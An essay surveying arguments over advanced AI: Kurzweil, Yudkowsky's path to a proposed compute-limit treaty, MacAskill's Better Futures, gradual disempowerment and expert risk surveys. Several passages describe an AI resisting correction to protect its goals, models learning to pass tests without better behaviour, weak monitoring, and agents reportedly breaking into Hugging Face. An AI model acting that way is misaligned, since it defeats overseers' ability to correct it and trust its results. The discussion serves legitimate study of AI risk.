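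Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than a broad ban. A ban, he argued, would prevent cures as well as weapons and drive the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it without supervision. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide."

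A ban is more likely to drive research underground when the work is easy to hide. A small biology laboratory is hard to find, but training a leading AI model takes an enormous data center. This argument against bans is therefore weaker for AI, the technology that now matters most, at least until training needs far less computing power.

Dertouzos also rejected Joy's proposal. He wrote that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars were good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo. But if people are that bad at predicting a technology's effects, they have just as little reason to be confident that it is worth having soon.

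Kurzweil did accept a narrower policy, "fine-grained relinquishment," in which people would give up particular pieces of dangerous work but keep the field. Max More discusses this policy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). By October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy agreed in at least one case that knowledge was too dangerous to spread, and they jointly argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

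The same dispute arose again in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bengio signed it to allow time for understanding and regulation. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter's criterion was too vague and those who paused might fall far behind those who refused. He also did not want to delay progress in medicine and clean energy. He wanted safety addressed "in a more tailored way" but did not describe specific measures.

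### Continue, defend and distribute

Kurzweil holds that people have a moral duty to realize the benefits of these technologies while controlling the dangers. He would continue development and build defenses alongside it, an approach close to Vitalik Buterin's later proposal to speed up protective technology first. The Cato Institute's reviewer describes several of the defenses. Laboratories would sequence a new virus in about a day and quickly design a vaccine. Protective nanorobots would act as an immune system against destructive ones that copy themselves. AI would help prevent a faulty sensor from setting off a nuclear war. Kurzweil considers better government and social institutions the most important protection.

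Kurzweil also wants people to share AI's powers widely, so that its effects reflect the values of all humanity and not just a few people. This would make it harder for one government or company to dominate everyone else, but it would also put dangerous abilities into more hands. If ten million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using such an ability to start a disaster, at least one of them almost certainly would. Wide distribution is therefore safe only where defenses can stop every attack or contain the damage. Kurzweil expects AI to strengthen defenses as quickly as it creates new threats. Even that might be too slow for self-copying nanorobots. The reviewer warns that protective nanorobots must be in place around the world before a chain reaction begins.

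## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from hurrying the singularity to calling for a ban

Kurzweil expects AI to absorb its values from the people who make it. As a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky believed instead that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it, whoever made it, so he wanted the singularity as soon as possible. He lost that belief in 2002, but for at least another decade he still hoped to see a superintelligence built on better foundations. He didn't begin asking governments to stop everyone from building one until the 2020s.

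### Why he was in a hurry

In November 1996, at 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay's best-known passage supposes that computers double in speed with every two years of research. Once AI systems that match people do the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

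2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which speed would be infinite. This is the vertical curve that Ord describes, and it leaves out the time that experiments and chip-making take.

In a later version of the essay, Yudkowsky gave a moral reason to hurry, which was that about 150,000 people were dying every day. He also worried that people would destroy themselves with nanotechnology weapons before superintelligence arrived, so he could see hurrying as cautious.

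His deepest reason concerned morality itself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed an argument he had made in 1997. People had failed for 2,500 years to work out what gives life meaning, so the problem was probably too hard for them and needed a superintelligence. Life might turn out to have no meaning, but he thought he could ignore that case. Let p be the chance that life has meaning. The expected value of any action is then

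p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so only the first affects the choice. By this reasoning, people who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity were saying either that doing so was right or that nothing was right.

The mistake is assigning zero value to the case where there is no meaning. Yudkowsky used "meaning" for a reason so compelling that any mind that grasped it would act on it. If no such reason exists, a superintelligence might have no cause to spare anyone, but people would still want to live. Their deaths would make building the machine much worse than not building it, so this case does affect the choice.

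In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) came close to seeing the danger and accepted it. He was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater." He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would barely change if the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 percent. He was judging the outcome from what Chalmers calls a neutral standpoint. He also argued that some generation would eventually have to choose between singularity and extinction, so there was no reason to put it off. But a later generation might face that choice with better odds, which is now the main reason he gives for waiting.

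### The argument that changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt seemed minor to him. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls thinking in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had just helped to found and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this preference. He started working out how to give a machine a fallback morality in case it found none for itself.

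The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long design for a benevolent machine. The machine would treat what its programmers told it about right and wrong as uncertain evidence, so that they could correct it later. But Yudkowsky still thought of this as a precaution, and did not yet believe that a superintelligence might turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

He changed his mind in 2002, when he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he defines this as a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. His examples are natural selection, which works without foresight, human intelligence, which plans, and a physical effect in a science-fiction story he was writing, which forced a particular outcome without any thought. Nobody could reason with such an effect about whether its outcome was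 good.

Yudkowsky came to picture a superintelligence similarly, as a machine with a model that predicts the outcome of each possible action and a utility function that scores each outcome. It takes the action with the highest expected score. A programmer could change the scores without changing the model, and the machine would predict and plan as well as before but pursue different outcomes. Learning moral philosophy would improve the model by helping the machine predict what people will say and do, but it would not change the scores. Intelligence and goals can therefore vary independently, a claim that Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis.

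Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone. As far as he could tell, it would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready. He had once built careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce it. Being more careful than every rival does not help either if the problem requires more care than anyone has taken. He decided that the only safe policy for someone so ignorant was to wait until he knew it was safe to proceed.

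Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He expected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful system, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that building AI sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. He was right that a group gains nothing by winning with an unsafe machine, but its restraint also protects nobody if its rivals carry on, as Legg's objection implied. Both points favor restraint that applies to everyone, which Yudkowsky did not call for until about fifteen years later.

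### A future with one value missing

The independence of intelligence and goals shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. In his January 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that nearly good goals could be almost as bad. People care about many things that depend on one another, including love, freedom, discovery and fairness. Leaving out certain ones would make nearly all of the future worthless, though other omissions would ruin only part of it.

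His best example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Imagine a machine that has every human value except this one and must fill 1,000 hours of somebody's life. To use invented numbers, the best single experience is worth 10 units the first time, and each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. Instead of repeating it, the machine could arrange 1,000 different experiences worth 6 units each on average.

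| Plan | Value by the machine's count | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| The best experience, 1,000 times | 10,000 | About 20 |
| 1,000 different experiences | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The machine is right about everything except boredom, which it doesn't account for. It therefore counts every repetition at the full 10 units and chooses the first plan, which gives the person a third of one percent of what was available.

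The result depends on how quickly repetition loses its value. If each repeat were worth 10 percent less than the last, the total would still be only about 100 units. But if every repeat were always worth half as much as the first, the person would get about 5,000 units, or 83 percent of the best available. Values are therefore fragile only where an error can grow without limit as the machine pursues its plan.

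The example also assumes that nobody can interrupt the machine. If it were an ordinary appliance, the person would complain after two or three hours and somebody would fix it. Small errors in a machine's values become disastrous when it is powerful enough to prevent people from correcting them. A machine that pursues a high score has an incentive to prevent correction, because a corrected machine would stop repeating the best experience. Yudkowsky therefore thinks developers need to get the values right the first time.

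### Would a more intelligent mind be more moral?

Some philosophers think reason can change a mind's goals. Immanuel Kant held that morality follows from reason, so a fully rational being would recognize its demands. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man has his facts right, but his indifference still seems irrational. If some goals are irrational, a mind that reasons better than people might abandon them, much as people give up beliefs that contradict the evidence.

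This reply may be right about what a perfectly rational mind would value, but developers need only build a system that is extremely good at predicting and planning. Such a system could recognize that its goal is unreasonable and still pursue it, as people often do when they know they are acting wrongly. Supporters of the Kantian view could answer that such people are not fully rational, but a superintelligence with the same failing would be no less dangerous.

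Even if superhuman minds did converge on morality, people might not survive, as Yudkowsky had recognized in 1998. For example, if the truly moral thing to do were to produce as much happiness as possible from the available resources, it might be right to replace humans with beings who need less to be happy.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, make a more practical objection in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They accept that an AI could have almost any goal but expect the usual training methods to produce decent ones. Children pick up their society's basic values within a few years, so these values cannot be very complicated. They also appear throughout human writing, so a model trained on it should learn them before it is capable enough to be dangerous. Developers can then adjust every connection in the model's network, which no parent can do to a child's brain.

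This is a strong reply to the boredom example. In 2009, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who had to specify each value and might forget one. A model trained on millions of stories and conversations learns about boredom from them, so nobody has to remember to include it. But such a model could understand boredom without caring whether anyone is bored, just as Yudkowsky's superintelligence could understand morality without its scores changing. Belrose and Pope have to show that training makes a model care about what it has learned, and that it keeps caring as it becomes more capable.

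Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts the second part. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might want something quite different once it is smarter. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more surviving children and gave them a desire for sex, which at the time was enough to produce children. People later invented contraceptives, and many now satisfy the desire without having children.

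In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope replies that natural selection could shape people's genes but could not correct what each person learned during life. Developers correct a model's behavior throughout its training, which makes the comparison with evolution much weaker. However, developers can correct only the faults they notice, and training that rewards the appearance of good behavior may teach a model merely to look well behaved.

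### What training achieved by 2026

Developers can now test whether values learned in one setting carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehavior fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. The most obvious method, training the model directly on cases like those in the test, improved its scores on the test but not on separate audits of its behavior.

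The advice training succeeded because the model applied what it had learned from other people's problems to its own conduct, which favors Belrose and Pope. But the direct method taught a model to pass a test without making it better behaved in general, and that failure supports Yudkowsky's worry. Developers who looked only at the test scores would have thought both methods worked.

A model that scores near zero on one test may also still fail on rare occasions. If it misbehaves in an average of one in every 1,000 choices, it has a better than one in three chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, but it would misbehave about 1,000 times in a million choices. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one failure can do.

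Later evidence from Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, of the team that studies Claude's inner workings, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over well and others do not, but it suggests that the good results are not yet typical, even at the company that produced them. OpenAI's agents, which also learned from human writing, still broke into Hugging Face in July.

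In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

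Together, these findings are evidence that training can give an AI decent values, at least at present levels of ability. They are much weaker evidence that those values will hold in a superintelligence. If current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that safety will disappear as models improve, and nobody can yet run Kutasov and colleagues' experiment on a mind far more intelligent than the experimenters.

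### From building it to banning it

Yudkowsky's views on policy changed much later than his views on the danger. In a 2003 critique, Hibbard quoted *Creating Friendly AI* as predicting that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable." In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues thought a treaty to restrict AI would be difficult to enforce and preferred to work toward a friendly AI. In 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilization was not handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it."

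He still had a clear idea of success. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature, and vanish when people no longer needed it.

By 2023, Yudkowsky had given up on building superintelligence first. That year he called for an international agreement in an article for *Time*, according to Abecassis, who writes for MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. They do not claim complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to a warning to a friend about to drink poison.

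A critic could reply that Yudkowsky has been very sure before. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects evidence that he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more fully. The record is a good reason not to share Yudkowsky's confidence just because he has it, but it cannot show whether his argument is sound.

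The case for a ban depends less on his confidence than it may seem. If extinction counts as zero, as before, and its chance is 10 percent, building superintelligence beats never building it only if a good outcome is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much as refusing. At 95 percent, it would have to be worth more than 20 times as much. Someone who cares mainly about future generations, and thinks they would do nearly as well without superintelligence, should refuse at either level of risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that for people alive today success could be worth more than 20 times as much, because they will otherwise die of old age.

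### How the ban would work

Yudkowsky and Soares drafted an example of the agreement they want in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their book. They measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. Countries would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP to a new international agency, which could monitor it and order a pause. They would have to prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10²³. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same FLOP limits for its own, closely related proposal.

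The draft relies on controlling chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could easily train a large new model on a cluster small enough to hide. The same 16 chips could reach the limit for further training of an existing model in about 73 days, which makes that rule much easier to break in secret.

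Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts some AI research and lets the agency's head tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. Research is harder to inspect than data centers, and a ban that lasted for decades would depend more and more on controlling research.

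The draft treaty proposes a kind of ban that Vinge did not examine, one where compliance can be checked. Checking is plausible because the chips are expensive and conspicuous. The treaty is weakest when a country refuses to join. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the danger from a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange and say that other countries must treat it accordingly. If a nuclear power refused to stop, enforcing the treaty could start a war.

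### Never, or not yet

Bostrom notes that the proposed treaty has no time limit, but he reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their wording mostly supports him. They say in the treaty's preamble that countries must prevent superintelligence "under present conditions," and they limit the book's central claim to "anything remotely like current techniques." They would have little reason to include either phrase if they opposed superintelligence in all circumstances. However, the treaty's first article forbids countries to develop it "by any means" and sets no test for lifting the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by members of MIRI's staff, says more explicitly that its aim is to postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards are in place, a delay of "potentially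 decades."

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence could help the world through the transition. This is one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky has long favored something like it. In December 2002, he wrote that he would like to see organizations work on enhancing human intelligence and would offer them his ideas if someone provided at least $100 million a year. Engineered children would need twenty years or more to grow up and master the subject. At current rates, more than a billion people would die in that time, and Yudkowsky once gave such deaths as a reason to hurry.

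## William MacAskill: why survival might not be enough for a good future

While Yudkowsky feared that a machine missing one value could ruin the future, William MacAskill thinks people could ruin most of it themselves, even with machines that obey them. MacAskill is a moral philosopher who taught at Oxford and now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In August 2025, Forethought published "Better Futures," an essay series in which he argues that humanity could avoid extinction, grow enormously rich and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

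### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is the value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

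As an illustration close to his own views, MacAskill supposes that Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent. The expected value is then

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

or 8 percent of the best feasible future. Certain survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. If survival stayed at 80 percent but every surviving future reached its full potential, the expected value would be 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

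The result holds for a wide range of numbers, because whichever quantity is lower has more room for improvement:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |

If someone puts the chance of survival at 80 percent, survival offers the larger gain only if they expect surviving futures to be more than 80 percent as good as the best possible future. But for someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, as in the bottom row, survival offers the larger gain.

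MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated or fragile, so its future is likely to be worse than average. That makes rescuing it less valuable than the simple multiplication implies.

MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that room for improvement matters little if nobody knows how to make the improvements. He claims only that work on flourishing is comparable in importance to work on survival. Almost everyone can recognize extinction as a failure, but people disagree about what flourishing is, so one group may see a reform as progress while another sees it as a permanent loss.

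### How one mistake could spoil the rest

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even this world might fall far short of the best feasible one.

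Their main reason is that the things that make a future good may multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a future scores 90 percent on four of them and 10 percent on a fifth. The average is a respectable 74 percent, but the product is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent. Individual lives can work like this. A man with good health, money and close friends who is also severely depressed may be no better off than most people.

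In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest model, five factors each take an independent random value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 3 percent of the maximum, and fewer than one in a thousand futures are worth more than half of it.

Digital minds are one likely source of error. If some AI systems can have experiences, they may come to far outnumber people. A society that treated them as property could mistreat most of its members, and they might never protest, because their designers could make them enjoy serving. But if digital minds had full voting rights, they could multiply quickly and outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

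Another question is how to divide space. The first settlers beyond the solar system might claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a few of the greediest could end up with almost everything. Equal shares might leave much of it with people who would waste it or use it for harm. Some environmentalists would want most of the universe left alone, while people who value flourishing lives above barren rock would consider that a terrible waste.

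The people who made such a mistake might be content with it. Many past societies accepted slavery and the subjection of women as normal, and most people now tolerate factory farms that keep tens of billions of animals in misery.

### Is the target really so narrow?

The five-factor model exaggerates the difficulty if the factors are related. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also divide space more sensibly than most. If all five factors always moved together, the average future would be worth about 17 percent of the maximum, and about 13 percent of futures would be worth more than half. The factors are probably partly related, so very good futures could be uncommon but not extremely rare.

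The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that people might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers without limit. Helping humanity survive and gain power could then do harm. Moorhouse replied in an April 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely.

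Much of the narrowness comes from the size of the universe. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Many people would find that absurd. They might think that value has an upper limit, which a hundred billion flourishing people would nearly reach.

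MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a limit on value creates its own problems. If one happy solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit, and suffering counts separately but in the same way, then one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to a lower limit equally far below zero. A civilization spread across 10²² stars would then lose over half its value because of misery around one star. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this and makes a great future fairly easy to reach. But if a civilization's joys and miseries exactly canceled out, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

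These are real difficulties, but the view without a limit has one at least as bad. It implies that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, published in April 2026, MacAskill lists this kind of result among the problems that led him to develop a new theory of population ethics with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

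"Better Futures" uses the same sort of gamble to define its percentages. A future is worth 10 percent if it is exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse to swap a common-sense utopia for that gamble must think the utopia is worth more than 10 percent. People who hold a person-affecting view have an obvious reason to refuse, since the gamble would probably kill everyone alive. They therefore count a much wider range of futures as good.

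People who are unsure which moral theory is right must also decide how to combine the theories' valuations. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 percent of the best feasible future under a theory with no upper limit on value, and 80 percent under each of two theories with a limit. The simple average is 53 percent, which would count as "mostly great" by their standard. They argue that fairer ways of combining the theories give more influence to the one without a limit, but they admit that the choice of method is contentious and can reverse the conclusion.

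A low percentage can also make a future sound bleaker than it would be. Moorhouse pointed out in the discussion thread that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's, and that all its joy and freedom would be real. The fraction matters when people choose which future to aim for, but a low one doesn't mean that an ordinary good future would be disappointing to live in.

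### Agreement, or a bargain

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Engineers build aircraft all the time, even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether future people would aim well enough.

One hope is that people will come to agree about what is good. Superintelligent advisers could correct their factual mistakes and show them arguments that no human would have found. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this would be enough. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. With far more powerful technology, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who also cares about knowledge would start building very different worlds. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them.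 If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in moral trade, which Ord describes in *Moral Trade* as an exchange that leaves both sides believing the world is better. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, but a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, people who care about digital minds could pay indifferent owners to treat those minds well.

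Bargaining works badly when both sides want all the same resources for incompatible purposes, and it also creates an opening for threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless people who care about them give up some of their wealth. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could wipe out most of the future's value. The blog post's author adds that moral trade matters only if some people have the right values, others don't, and the people with the right values have real power. These conditions are less demanding than they sound, since MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a very small minority might be enough, but they do require power to be widely shared.

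These arguments changed MacAskill's mind. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of its potential. He later raised the figure to nearly 10 percent, then lowered it to between 5 and 10. A roughly tenfold change based on argument alone suggests that the exact number is not very reliable.

### Losing influence without a takeover

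People need something to offer in order to bargain, and AI could take that away. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders.

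If AI does this work better and more cheaply, any company or government that keeps relying on people falls behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people makes sense for the company or government making it, but together these decisions remove much of the reason to look after ordinary people. Citizens might still vote, but their votes could count for less. A government that gets its money from a few AI companies could neglect its citizens, as some oil states do, because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Companies with growing political influence could then push for laws that speed up the replacement.

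MacAskill has a similar worry. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he predicts that human labor will become worthless soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and that power will shift to those who can afford the most computing. He makes preventing autocracy one of his priorities.

The comparison with oil states also offers some hope, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and used the money for the public. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers. But Norway still needed people to staff its hospitals, police and army, and a fully automated state would not. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not help people who owned nothing important. If people lost their influence permanently, that would count as a failure of Surviving in MacAskill's scheme, even if nobody died.

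### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people avoid all these failures, technology is as advanced as it can get, society is just, and machines do every job better than people can. He then asks what people would have left to do. Leisure would be only a partial answer, because much of it also serves a practical purpose. Few people would go jogging for their health if a pill kept them equally fit, or study a language if a device could put it into their brains. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would raise their children better.

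Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. Pleasure and beauty don't have to be useful, and people can do things for their own sake. They can also give themselves goals that rule out shortcuts. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but that would not be playing golf. Some purposes would remain without anyone having to invent them, because they require a particular person. If a woman promises her dying father that she will tend his garden herself, a robot can't keep the promise for her.

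Whether this is enough depends partly on whether a purpose has to meet a real need. Someone who finds meaning in curing the sick would lose something that no game could replace. But the sick would gain much more, so this loss is a poor reason to hold back the cures. If purpose is one of the factors that are multiplied together, Bostrom's examples suggest it would fall but stay well above zero.

### Aiming for a good place to decide

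In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He prefers this intermediate goal to choosing an ideal society now, since most past utopias look appalling today. Such a society would have a very low risk of catastrophe, keep many possible futures open and make its big decisions through careful debate. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

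The idea of a viatopia partly answers an objection in Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which draws on the philosopher Karl Popper. The objection is that nobody can know what people will discover later, so any ranking of distant futures rests on guesses about what they will contain. A viatopia requires no such ranking, but its builders would still have to guess which conditions lead to better decisions.

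Keeping options open can also mean losing the chance to make some bargains. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* explains that some bargains, like insurance, are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might each agree to share the benefits while either could lose. Once one had won, it would have much less reason to agree.

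The idea of viatopia leaves open how fast AI should arrive. MacAskill asks whether people should accelerate it to cure diseases or slow down to gain wisdom and security, and he warns against pursuing quick benefits in ways that harm the long term. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), he proposes that once a panel of experts confirms that AI has passed an agreed threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. A month is very little time to settle questions such as the rights of digital minds, so most of the preparation would have to happen before the pause.

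A participant in the discussion thread was surprised that MacAskill preferred a later pause to an immediate one. If the future is likely to fall so far short, the participant argued, people should pause now and work out how to make AI a competent moral adviser, because some chances to improve the future will disappear early in the transition. Another replied that an international pause in two years might do ten times as much good, since AI could by then help with the research, but conceded that arguing over the date might make any pause less likely. Waiting also assumes that governments will still be able to pause in two years, when they and their economies may depend much more on AI.

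## Surveys of AI researchers: hope and the chance of disaster in the same answers

MacAskill's percentages are one philosopher's judgment. Surveys of people who build or study AI have found a similar mixture of hope and worry for more than a decade. Most researchers think advanced AI will probably do more good than harm, but many of them also see a serious chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

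### What experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters," people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of the experts surveyed in April and May expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8 percent of the superforecasters and 42 percent of the public.

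In two later surveys, the panel forecast specific benefits and dangers under scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical work.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 in the slow scenario and 500,000 in the rapid one. But the forecasts show little improvement in how people feel about their lives. People rated their lives 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeds 6.1 in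 any scenario.

For the dangers, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
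| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Compared with slow progress, rapid progress comes with ten more years of life expectancy and a catastrophe risk this century that is 8 percentage points higher. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how bad the catastrophe would be. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people but not from extinction, and the question's definition of catastrophe includes both.

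At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the April and May survey, but the institute's summaries give no response rates.

In a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent within five years, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.3 percent, about 70 times lower.

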